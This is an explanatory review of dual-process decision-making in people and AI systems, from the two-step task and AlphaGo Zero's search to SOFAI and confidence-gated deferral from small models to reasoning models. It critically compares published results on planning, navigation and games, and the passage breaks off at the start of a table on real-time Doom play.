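The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. For example, suppose the best option on the pink screen pays out 40 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen 70 per cent. The planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that of B is 0.61. If the recent win has left A with a cached value of 0.6 and B with 0.5, a person with a weight of 0.39 values A at 0.56 and B at 0.54 and so slightly favours A, while anyone with a weight above about 0.45 favours B.

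Like C in the jelly bean calculation, w does not show how the two processes combine. Daw and colleagues also kept w constant for each person, because they expected the drifting rewards to keep the balance between the controllers roughly steady. The fit is therefore evidence that people use both kinds of value, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty determines which one they use.

The evidence for planning depends on details of the task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. A person might learn the habit "after a win on the blue screen, choose B", which takes no look-ahead but produces the same switch to B that planning would. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare found that small changes to the design can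 make purely model-free agents produce the pattern usually attributed to planning.

The task also gives people little reason to plan. In the example above, a win is 30 percentage points more likely on the blue screen, but choosing B over A raises the chance of winning by only 12 points because the transitions are partly random. Akam and colleagues point out that experimenters need some randomness to tell the strategies apart, although it makes planning less worthwhile.

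Recent results vary widely. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, published in 2025, reports a mean weight of 0.63 in a study of alcohol use disorder, well above the 2011 median. When the researchers fitted the model to choices simulated with known weights, the estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.82, so an individual's estimated weight is only approximate. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, also from 2025, found no planning on the two-step task in either brain-damaged patients or the comparison group, but did find planning deficits in the patients on a game of four-in-a-row. The comparison group's result suggests that the two-step task can miss planning in people who are capable of it.

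A bias towards one strategy can also be mistaken for a fault in the arbiter. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) describes monkeys that could learn either which object or which action was rewarded. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on the action-based strategy and responded faster. The paper suggests that they may default to this strategy because it takes less effort, and its model can explain the bias without any damage to arbitration.

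Brain recordings have made the separation between the controllers less clear. On the standard view, activity in the ventral striatum should reflect only errors in model-free predictions. In Daw and colleagues' scans, it also reflected values computed by planning, especially in people whose choices relied on those values. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traced both kinds of learning across the prefrontal cortex and striatum of rhesus monkeys.

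Daw and colleagues proposed that the planner might train the habit system as well as compete with it. The habit system would then store the planner's recommended actions, so the person could take them later without planning again.

### A policy that guides the search and learns from it

DeepMind built a loop of this kind into AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), its fast process is a neural network with two outputs. One is a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. The other is a value, which estimates who will win. The slow process, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations through many short simulations. At each position s, a simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

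Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. P is the policy's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves b from that position, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After the search, in competitive play, the program chooses the move with the most visits.

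In the chess position from earlier, the policy prefers queen takes knight, but the rook move is better. Suppose the policy gives the queen move a probability of 0.6 and the rook move 0.1, and c is 1.5. After 100 visits, the search has tried the queen move 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and the rook move 10 times with an average of 0.3. The formula gives the queen move a score of 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21 and the rook move 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44, so the next simulation follows the rook move.

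An untried move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets an exploration bonus of only 0.015 at this stage, so the search probably won't try it. After 10,000 visits the bonus is 0.15. A low probability therefore only delays a move, whereas a fixed shortlist of five moves would exclude it permanently.

The program then retrains the network on the search results. Training moves the policy's probability for each move towards the share of visits that move received in the search, and the value towards the result of the game. The next search starts from a better policy and produces better training data. During self-play, the program adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the current position, so the search sometimes tries moves the policy rates near zero.

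The policy guides the search, which then selects the move. This arrangement fits neither psychological account. It is not default-interventionist, because the search runs on every move without needing a trigger. It is not parallel-competitive, because the search depends on the network throughout, so the two are not independent competitors.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's play. With 5 seconds per move, the program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no tournament could measure such odds directly. Even so, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program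 that beat the European champion in 2015, so the policy already contained much of what a strong player needs.

DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style chess network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then tested it with different amounts of search.

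| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches added about as much as the next 99,900. An agent short of time could therefore search briefly on most moves and at length in difficult positions.

### How strong play without search has become

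Training on search results has made fast chess policies much stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself with search. The network is rated 2374 when it plays the policy's top move and 2466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best, which is really a search one move deep. An earlier DeepMind network that also evaluates every legal move is rated 2299 on the same scale.

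Leela's play with search also improved by more than 100 points when the new network replaced an older one. The better fast process made the slow one more effective, but not unnecessary.

Published ratings can't show exactly how far the best search-free networks are behind full engines, because the scales differ. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Leela at 3444 and Stockfish, another engine that searches, at 3652 in April 2026, but these ratings come from a different pool of opponents. The pool matters a great deal, since *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the earlier DeepMind network is rated 2895 against people in online blitz games and 2299 against other programs.

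For this reason, they avoid calling such networks grandmasters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does use the label for the policy network that Miłosz and colleagues started from, and reports that the network won all five games against a person rated above 2100. A 2100 rating is well below grandmaster strength, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess.

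Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve that policy by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points (±8). A version trained only on chess puzzles solved more puzzles but lost 258 points in games, so training a fast process on difficult cases can make it worse overall.

The original policy failed more often on longer puzzles, which is where search helps most. It solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 93 per cent with a mate in three and 58 per cent with a mate in five. Longer puzzles are harder partly because every move has to be right. But finding the first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four, and the policy solved 77 per cent of those. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, it found the first move of a mate in five only about 75 per cent of the time (58/77).

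The right move was the policy's second choice in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed. A slow process that examined only the policy's top few moves would therefore usually examine the right one.

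## SOFAI: a fast solver whose answer is checked before a slow one is called

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is an architecture that researchers at IBM and several universities have been developing since 2020. The gate that decides when to call its slow solver resembles the one that Keramati and colleagues proposed for animals. The project began with a list of open questions in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020). These included whether slow reasoning in a machine should be sequential, as it is in people, or use parallel threads, and when a machine should switch between fast and slow processes or combine them.

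The team chose a default-interventionist design. Fast solvers start automatically on every problem, and a slow solver runs only if a separate metacognitive module, the gate, calls it. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in another paper called *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe this as "clearly an S1-by-default architecture", where S1 means the fast system. They say this design lets the agent act sooner when it doesn't need the slow solver, and lets the gate take the fast solver's answer and confidence into account. Only the second of these is an advantage over pre-emptive choice.

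When the slow solver runs, its answer replaces the fast one without any comparison between them, so SOFAI has a gate but no arbiter.

### How the gate decides

The most detailed published version moves an agent across a grid, one cell at a time, in up to eight directions. Some cells and some directions carry penalties. The agent doesn't know where the penalties or the goal are. For each move, the fast solver proposes a direction and gives its confidence. The gate of Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, then works through these steps:

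1. It computes trust in the fast solver, which is the lower of two numbers: the solver's confidence in this move, and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint.
2. It accepts the move if trust is above a risk-aversion setting (from 0 to 1) and the agent's reward so far is no worse than its usual reward at this cell, within a 5 per cent tolerance. Otherwise it continues.
3. It divides the slow solver's average time per move by the time remaining. This ratio is the expected cost. If it is above 1, there isn't enough time, and the fast move stands.
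4. Occasionally it picks a solver by coin toss, to gain experience of both. The probability of this is a small constant, ε, multiplied by 1 minus the risk aversion.
5. Otherwise it estimates the gain, which is the reward it expects from using the slow solver in this cell minus the reward it expects from the proposed move. It calls the slow solver if the gain is at least the cost minus a correction called reflection.

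Between problems, the module calculates the correction by rerunning some recent trajectories using only the slow solver. If these reruns score better than the agent's original ones, the correction is positive and the gate calls the slow solver more readily. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that does this after every 25 trajectories, using the most recent 20 per cent of them.

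In this example, which uses invented numbers, the fast solver proposes going right with a confidence of 0.7. Of its past moves, 90 per cent broke no constraint, so trust is 0.7. This is below the risk aversion of 0.8, so the gate doesn't accept the move yet. The slow solver takes 20 ms on average and 200 ms remain, so it would use a 0.1 share of the remaining time. With ε at 0.1, the chance of a coin toss is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Assume no toss happens. From this cell, the slow solver has usually gone on to a reward of −30, and moving right has led to −60. Suppose this 30-point gain is scaled to 0.25, to make it comparable with the share of time, and the correction is 0.05. The gain of 0.25 exceeds 0.1 − 0.05, so the gate calls the slow solver. With only 40 ms left, the share would be 0.5 and the gate would keep the fast move.

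Like Keramati and colleagues' gate, this one avoids circularity because it doesn't need the slow solver's answer. It also has the same weakness. The estimates in step 5 are averages over past experience, so they might not reflect a sudden danger in a familiar cell.

The tolerance in step 2 also makes the test stricter when rewards are negative, as they usually are on these grids. The published rule multiplies the usual reward by 0.95. If the usual reward is −100, the threshold becomes −95, and an agent at −98 fails despite doing slightly better than usual. Under this rule, lowering the multiplier to 0.5 should lead to more calls to the slow solver. In the experiments, it led to fewer, so the program probably compares rewards differently.

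### Results on the grid

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues generated ten random grids, each with 18 penalised cells and four penalised directions, and ran 500 trajectories on each. The agent lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each violation, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten could take the agent somewhere it hadn't chosen to go.

The fast solver looks up past moves from the current cell and picks the one with the best expected reward. The slow solver has two ratings for each move, one that includes the penalties and one that ignores them. Its attention switches between the ratings at random, and preferences build up over many steps until the preference for one move reaches a threshold. This process is slow, but it doesn't involve searching ahead. Both ratings come from earlier reinforcement learning, so the slow solver also starts with information that the fast one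 lacks.

The slow solver alone averaged a reward of −208.1 and took 236 ms per trajectory. The table shows results for five fast solvers that differ in how often they move at random.

| Random moves | Fast solver alone | SOFAI | SOFAI's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,244.8 | −213.2 | 207 ms |
| 75% | −1,280.4 | −179.1 | 148 ms |
| 50% | −721.2 | −146.2 | 110 ms |
| 25% | −452.6 | −121.5 | 70 ms |
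| 0% | −621.7 | −156.4 | 100 ms |

The best fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, because the version that made no random moves could get stuck in loops. It took only 1.3 ms per trajectory. Adding the gate and the slow solver improved its average reward by 331 points, and the combination was more than three times as fast as the slow solver alone.

Rewards varied widely between trajectories, with standard deviations of 191 for SOFAI with the best fast solver, 437 for the slow solver and 652 for the fast one. SOFAI's 87-point advantage over the slow solver would have a standard error of about 7 points if all 5,000 trajectories were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the trajectories come from ten grids and each trajectory builds on experience from earlier ones. The averages also don't show whether SOFAI did better on most grids or much better on a few.

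With a random fast solver, SOFAI did almost as well as the slow solver alone, because the gate mostly called the slow solver. With the best fast solver, raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22 to 34 per cent and cut violations from 1.75 to 0.94 per trajectory.

The −121.5 result comes from the run with risk aversion at 1. At that setting, trust can never exceed the threshold and the chance of a coin toss is zero, so the gate never accepts a move at step 2. The decision then depends only on the time check and the comparison of gain with cost.

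SOFAI also relied more on its fast solver as it gained experience. The fast solver that never moved at random was making most of the moves after about 150 trajectories. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version over 1,000 trajectories in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, and its fast solver was making most of the moves after about 450. They explain that SOFAI's fast solver learns from the slow solver's moves, which a fast solver running alone has no access to.

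SOFAI's fast solver has better experience to draw on than the fast solver run alone, so some of SOFAI's improvement over that baseline may come from this experience and not from the gate's choices. A fairer baseline would train the fast solver on the slow solver's moves and then run it alone.

### Comparisons the experiments leave out

Both the main experiment and the appendix compare SOFAI only with each solver alone and with variants of itself. Neither includes a parallel or pre-emptive arrangement. The appendix reports new runs on a faster computer, with three or four penalised directions, and these results are less favourable to SOFAI than the main ones.

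| Penalised directions | Slow solver alone | Best SOFAI result | Best SOFAI result with a random fast solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −40.3 in 63 ms | −38.4 in 12 ms | −351.3 in 70 ms |
| Four | −157.7 in 101 ms | −195.7 in 34 ms | −906.0 in 78 ms |

With four penalised directions, the slow solver alone earned a better average reward than every version of SOFAI. With three, only one version beat it, and by less than 2 points. In most of these runs, SOFAI was faster but earned less reward.

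The gate also failed to protect the agent from a random fast solver. Risk aversion must have been set below 1 in these tests, because changing the tolerance affected the results, which could not happen at 1. The gate could then accept random moves at step 2 without estimating the gain from calling the slow solver. Its protection against a bad fast solver evidently depends on the designer's settings.

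A parallel version would run the slow solver on every move, at about 21 ms each, so it would lose nearly all of SOFAI's speed advantage. It might earn more reward, since an arbiter could compare the two solvers' moves before choosing one.

A pre-emptive version might perform much like SOFAI. The gate mostly uses the history of the current cell, which is available before the fast solver answers. When the fast solver makes no random moves, it looks up its proposal in that same history, so a pre-emptive rule could predict the proposal. Running the fast solver first takes only about 0.1 ms per move, but the experiment doesn't show that having its answer improves the gate's decisions. The 2021 paper distinguishes SOFAI from algorithm portfolio selection, an established pre-emptive method that picks a solver for each problem, but the later experiments don't compare the two.

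Designers can also train the gate instead of setting its thresholds by hand. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a gate that chooses between a fast policy's action and plans of several lengths. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning further ahead takes longer. The fast policy is a group of neural networks, and the gate receives a measure of their uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and its own recent choices. It doesn't receive the raw state of the environment, because that would make the gate unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy.

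The agent reached its goals sooner than agents that always reacted or always planned, and it planned less as its fast policy improved. It was again compared mainly with fixed strategies, so we don't know whether a pre-emptive or parallel arrangement would have done better.

### Planning problems, where a program can check the answer

On the grid, the gate has to estimate whether a move is good. In classical planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, the gate can simulate the proposed plan and count the goals it achieves. Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) built a version of SOFAI for such problems in *Fast and Slow Planning*. Its fast solvers include Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and a program that retrieves the plan for the most similar past problem.

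On 700 block-stacking problems, this system solved 671 within a 60-second limit, compared with 586 for Fast Downward, the search-based planner it used as its slow solver. But the system took 18.5 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 for Fast Downward, and plans that achieved only half of the goals counted as solved.

Fabiano and colleagues also tested 240 problems about what agents know. For example, a plan might have to let one agent learn how a coin in a box has landed without letting another find out. SOFAI solved 222 of these problems, taking 14.5 seconds on average, while the slow planner alone solved 149 and averaged 42.7 seconds. A version of SOFAI that retrieved an old plan at random solved 181, so random retrieval was enough to gain 32 of the 73 extra solutions.

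Using the fast solver more often could also limit learning. One version accepted retrieved plans 115 times instead of 86 and solved only 197 problems. Fabiano and colleagues suggest that this version called the slow planner too rarely to build a useful stock of plans.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports a stricter test that accepted only fully correct plans, with 100 problems in each of six domains. The test paired Plansformer with either Fast Downward or LPG, a local-search planner.

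| Planner | Average time | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.2 s | 71% | 68% |
| Fast Downward | 17.1 s | 76% | 76% |
| LPG | 0.7 s | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.7 s | 84% | 81% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76% |

SOFAI improved on Fast Downward in all three respects. But LPG alone solved every problem in about a quarter of the time SOFAI with LPG took, so the combination is worthwhile only if short plans matter. Most of the benefit in plan length comes from Plansformer, whose correct plans are nearly always the shortest possible. The gate always detects whether a plan works, but it doesn't check length, so it would also accept a long correct plan.

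### Dual Process Motion Planning

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applies the same kind of gate to robot paths. A neural policy proposes a complete path in simulation. The gate accepts the path only if it reaches the goal without a collision. If the path fails and there is time, the gate calls a slow solver.

The experiments used two slow solvers. One, model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the path. The other uses control barrier functions (CBF) to adjust each command just enough to keep the robot clear of obstacles. The table gives averages over six kinds of map, with 500 problems each. Quality combines path length, smoothness and clearance from obstacles, and covers successful paths only.

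| System | Success | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy alone | 36.4% | 230 ms | 0.601 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5,708 ms | 0.844 |
| Neural policy, then MPC | 85.1% | 4,979 ms | 0.780 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 657 ms | 0.795 |
| Neural policy, then CBF | 84.1% | 983 ms | 0.734 |

The gate cut the average time by 13 per cent compared with MPC alone, and success rose slightly because the policy solved a few problems that MPC couldn't. The savings came mainly from easy maps. On maps with a few large obstacles, the average time fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds with no loss of success. On long slalom courses, the average time rose slightly because the policy usually failed and the system then had to run MPC as well. For the same reason, the slowest tenth of problems took at least 8.1 seconds, compared with 7.1 for MPC alone.

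With CBF, the combination was slower than the slow solver alone. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the time spent running the policy before a solver that already needs little computation. But running both solvers on every problem should take about 887 ms, and they measured 983 ms, so something else in the combined system must also take time.

Path quality fell with both slow solvers. The gate checks only that a path avoids collisions and reaches its destination, so it accepts a clumsy path even when the slow solver would have found a much better one.

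Yan and colleagues also retrained the policy on the slow solvers' successes. On a separate set of problems, the success rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent for the policy retrained on CBF's successes, but only from 26 to 30 per cent for the one retrained on MPC's. On maps with a series of walls, the MPC-trained policy's success rate fell from 13 to 4 per cent. They think a reactive policy can imitate CBF's short, local corrections more easily than MPC's long routes. Practice may therefore transfer a skill to the fast process only if that process can perform it.

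### Passing on the rejected answer

A rejected fast answer could still serve as a starting point for the slow solver. Yan and colleagues tried this with MPC and found no consistent saving in time. On maps with concave obstacles, where heading straight for the goal leads into a trap, MPC solved fewer problems this way. Of the 364 problems that reached MPC in both versions, it solved 331 from scratch and 311 when it started from the policy's failed path. The failed path could steer MPC towards the same trap.

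The language-model version of SOFAI had mixed results. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model feedback on its errors and let it retry up to 15 times before calling a reasoning model. The tasks were to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, and to fix a bug in a program. On networks of 25 points, the system solved 42 per cent of problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2 per cent. The system fixed 70 per cent of the Python bugs and 73 per cent of the C++ bugs, compared with 37 and 40 per cent for the reasoning model alone.

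These gaps are weak evidence about the default-interventionist arrangement itself, because the fast model had several attempts, with an exact check after each, while the reasoning model worked alone without that feedback. A reasoning model with the same feedback might have closed much of the gap.

Khandelwal and colleagues also varied what the reasoning model received when the fast model failed. Including the failed attempts improved results in debugging but often worsened them in colouring. The researchers suggest that a failed attempt helps when only a small part of it needs to change, as in a program with one bug, and hurts when the whole solution may need revising. The motion-planning result fits this explanation, since a robot that has driven into a trap usually needs a different route.

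## Fast decision models that defer to a reasoning model when unsure

On planning problems, SOFAI's gate can run a program that tests whether the fast solver's plan works. Most of an agent's decisions have no such test. For example, a program can't verify that a complaint belongs with the billing team without making the same judgement itself. For these decisions, the gate has to rely on the fast model's confidence, and in September 2026 several developers released models designed to provide it.

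### Models that return probabilities instead of text

TypeSafe AI released the first of these models, Jev, on 15 September. Jev reads its input and answers in a single pass through the network, whereas an ordinary language model needs another pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. As Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, a developer sends Jev text with one or more questions, each asking for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. It answers in numbers, including a probability for each option on a list. Researchers call Jev a typed-decision model because the developer fixes the type of answer in advance. Free versions such as Kev and Laya followed within weeks.

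*What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026) reports Jev's answers to questions about a message from a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.66 that "frustrated" was the right word for their mood. Jev took 0.45 seconds, while an ordinary language model took 1.38 seconds to answer the same questions in text.

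A developer needs only a threshold and a reasoning model to turn Jev into a default-interventionist agent. With the threshold at 0.8, the agent keeps Jev's first two answers and sends the question about mood to the reasoning model, whose answer replaces Jev's. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev to be well calibrated. If it is, the billing answer has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, and the reasoning model will never check it.

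TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate". Jev chooses only among the options it receives, so it can't invent an answer, but it can still give the wrong option a high probability.

Some decisions need more than one pass. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of 738 real decisions by how many tokens of reasoning another model needed to get them right. Jev was right on 99 per cent of decisions that needed fewer than 250 tokens and 50 per cent of those that needed more than 4,000.

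These are not always the questions that mislead people. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. Jev picks the right answer, 5 cents, when it is among the options. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) explains that Jev succeeds when the input contains enough information to judge each option, as it does here. On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, Jev alone solves only 31 per cent of games.

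### A gate inside a written procedure

AnyS1, a system that Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, applies such a gate to agents that follow written instructions. It first converts the instructions into a program with three kinds of step. Ordinary code performs fixed steps, such as checking a price against a budget. A large language model does the open-ended writing. When a step requires a choice from a list, a small typed-decision model answers first, and the large model takes over if the small one's confidence is below a threshold. AnyS1 therefore uses pre-emptive choice to assign the first two kinds of step and default-interventionist control for the third.

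In one logged run, the agent had to buy a navy fleece-lined women's winter coat for less than $90. It deferred to the large model when the small model's confidence was below 0.948. The small model judged with a confidence of 0.955 that the search results included the right kind of product, so the agent kept that answer. The small model's confidence in its top choice among the nine products was only 0.358, so the large model chose instead and picked a $24.99 coat over a cheap cardigan. That coat didn't come in navy, so the agent went back, deferred the choice of product again, and bought a navy coat for $36.99.

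Li and colleagues tested AnyS1 on customer service, household tasks and online shopping. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for the first two and a score out of 100 for shopping.

| Who chooses from the lists | Customer service | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 83.2 | 96.3 | 66.9 |
| Small model with a gate | 84.3 | 95.5 | 68.1 |
| Small model without a gate | 84.3 | 40.3 | 66.3 |

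The gate made little difference in customer service, where the small model's confidence was above the threshold for 98 per cent of choices. It prevented a collapse in performance on the household tasks, where each task takes many steps and one bad choice about where to search leads to others. The gate let the small model make half of these choices, and the small model disagreed with the large model on 3.8 of every 100 choices in the task. If the gate had picked the same number of choices at random, the models would have disagreed on 16 of every 100.

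AnyS1 cost 89 per cent less on average than a large model that read the instructions and did everything itself. Most of this saving came from converting the instructions into a program, which cut costs by 81 per cent even when the large model made every choice. The small model and its gate then removed roughly 40 per cent of the remaining cost.

The right threshold varies by task. Li and colleagues normally set it using 50 practice runs, choosing the lowest value at which the small model agreed with the large one at least 95 per cent of the time. When they used one threshold for every task, the small model made 40 per cent of the customer-service choices and always agreed with the large model, but it made 55 per cent of the shopping choices and agreed only 80 per cent of the time. Even when the models agree, the choice can be wrong, because the large model also makes mistakes.

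Training affects how useful a model's confidence is. Li and colleagues trained their small model with label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below full certainty. Without it, the model was just as accurate, but its confidence was close to 1 even in unfamiliar situations. The confidence threshold had to rise to 0.998, and answers above it matched the reference answers 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent with label smoothing.

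Too little confidence can also lead to unnecessary checks. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, used Jev to supervise a coding agent, including by judging whether its work was complete. In one group of runs, 87 per cent passed, but Jev's average estimate of the probability that a run was complete was only 0.50, so it kept asking the agent to verify correct work. Jev's supervision raised the cost per attempt by 19 per cent and left the pass rate at 73 per cent. A control that made the same kinds of intervention at random, with the same frequencies, was cheaper.

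### Deferring about 15 per cent of steps

The fast process can also be an ordinary language model. In ReDAct, by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), a small model reasons briefly about each step and proposes an action. The gate computes the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens, which is high when the model assigned those tokens low probability. If the average exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and its choice overrides the proposed action.

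Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice games, aiming for an average of five calls to the large model per game. They then ran 400 games of ALFWorld, each limited to 50 steps. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large model was GPT-5.2.

| Arrangement | Games solved | Large-model calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9 |
| Deferral when unsure | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16 |
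| Deferral at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45 |

The gated agent matched the large model while calling it about 15 per cent as often, at about a third of the cost. Its 2.5-point lead is too small to show that it was better. On MiniGrid, a game in which the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, it solved 95 per cent of games, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone and 85.5 per cent for the small model alone.

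Random deferral did surprisingly well, achieving 8.7 of the 12.5 points that the gate gained on ALFWorld. The remaining 3.8 points are only about 1.3 standard errors. The small model often went wrong by getting stuck in loops, and calling a large model at any point may break the loop. Deferral when unsure also beat random deferral in the other model pairings, so the confidence signal probably helps, but on this evidence it helps less than having a large model to call.

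The small model's confidence was also a fairly weak signal of whether a step was good. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 labelled as good or bad, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. Confidence in the written reasoning separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.62.

### Sensitivity determines what the gate can gain

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) used the shooting game Doom to measure how the benefit of a confidence gate depends on the fast model. Software described the situation in text and asked the model for a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. The slow process was Qwen3.6, a reasoning model that can also read images.

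Bailo first tested the models offline, with no time limit, on 600 command questions drawn from 42 recorded games. An answer counted as right if it matched that of a rule-based program. The gate deferred the 30 per cent of answers in which the fast model was least confident. Qwen3.6 alone was right on 69 per cent of the questions.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
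|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, trained on Doom | 59% | 0.87 | 72% | 11 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |
| doomGemma, trained on Doom | 86% | 0.86 | 84% | 3 points |

The base version of Laya was slightly less accurate than Kev 9B but worked much better with the reasoner. Random deferral would have raised accuracy to about 60 per cent (0.7 × 56 + 0.3 × 69), while the confidence gate raised it to 75. A perfect gate, which deferred only Laya's mistakes, would have reached 76. Kev 9B's confidence was such a poor guide to its mistakes that the gate did no better than random deferral. Across nine models not trained on Doom, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the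 gain over random deferral was 0.87.

Calibration was a poor guide to this gain. The two best-calibrated of these nine models ranked in the middle for sensitivity.

A second requirement is that the slow process be more accurate than the fast one on the decisions it receives. In the doomGemma row, the model's confidence was informative, but the reasoner was less accurate than doomGemma, so deferral made the results worse. The slow process also has to make different mistakes. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.6 shared the fast models' tendency to choose to collect items, and the gain for the base version of Laya fell from 15 points to 7.

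Laya's high AUROC mostly reflects the difference between fights and exits. It was right on 98 per cent of the questions where the correct command was to attack, and on none where it was to go to the exit. Its confidence was high in fights and low at exits, which was enough to make the gate work. But among questions with the same kind of correct answer, the AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. A pre-emptive rule such as "call the reasoner whenever no enemy is in sight" might therefore capture much of the same gain without using Laya's confidence, though Bailo didn't test one.

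The 75 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated, because Bailo picked the best model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure the result. To correct for this, Bailo repeatedly split the games in half, made both choices on one half and measured the gain on the other. The gain over random deferral was then 13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 18. The lead over the better of the two models alone was 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 11, so the combination did not reliably beat the reasoner.

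Part of the gain came from the order of the options, which is always the same in the game software. The first option was correct in 41 per cent of questions. With the fast models' options shuffled, the held-out gain over random deferral fell to 8 points (2 to 14), and the combination scored 5 points below the reasoner alone (−13 to 2). The model selected for sensitivity was now usually the smallest Kev model, which was wrong on 61 per cent of the shuffled questions. Even if a perfect gate deferred half of that model's answers, more than a fifth of the rest would be wrong. A fast model paired with a reasoner therefore needs reasonable accuracy as well as high sensitivity.

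### Reasoning while the game continues

Offline, the reasoner had no time limit. It wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, but the live game needs a decision every half second, so the reasoner is too slow to answer 30 per cent of them. In real-time play, Bailo's gate instead called the reasoner when certain events occurred. The fast model kept playing until the reasoner had chosen a command, which then overrode the fast model until the plan ended. In most versions, a plan ended when the agent completed it, found it impossible or took heavy damage, or after 45 seconds.

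Bailo ran 33 three-minute games, three for each of eleven versions of the agent, all on one map. No agent reached the exit, and only one came within 4 metres of it. The table gives averages for six versions. In the control, the same gate triggered a fixed command to explore, with no reasoning. Map cells are squares in a grid laid over the map.

| Fast model | When the gate opens | Map cells visited | Doors opened | Deaths | Decisions under a plan |
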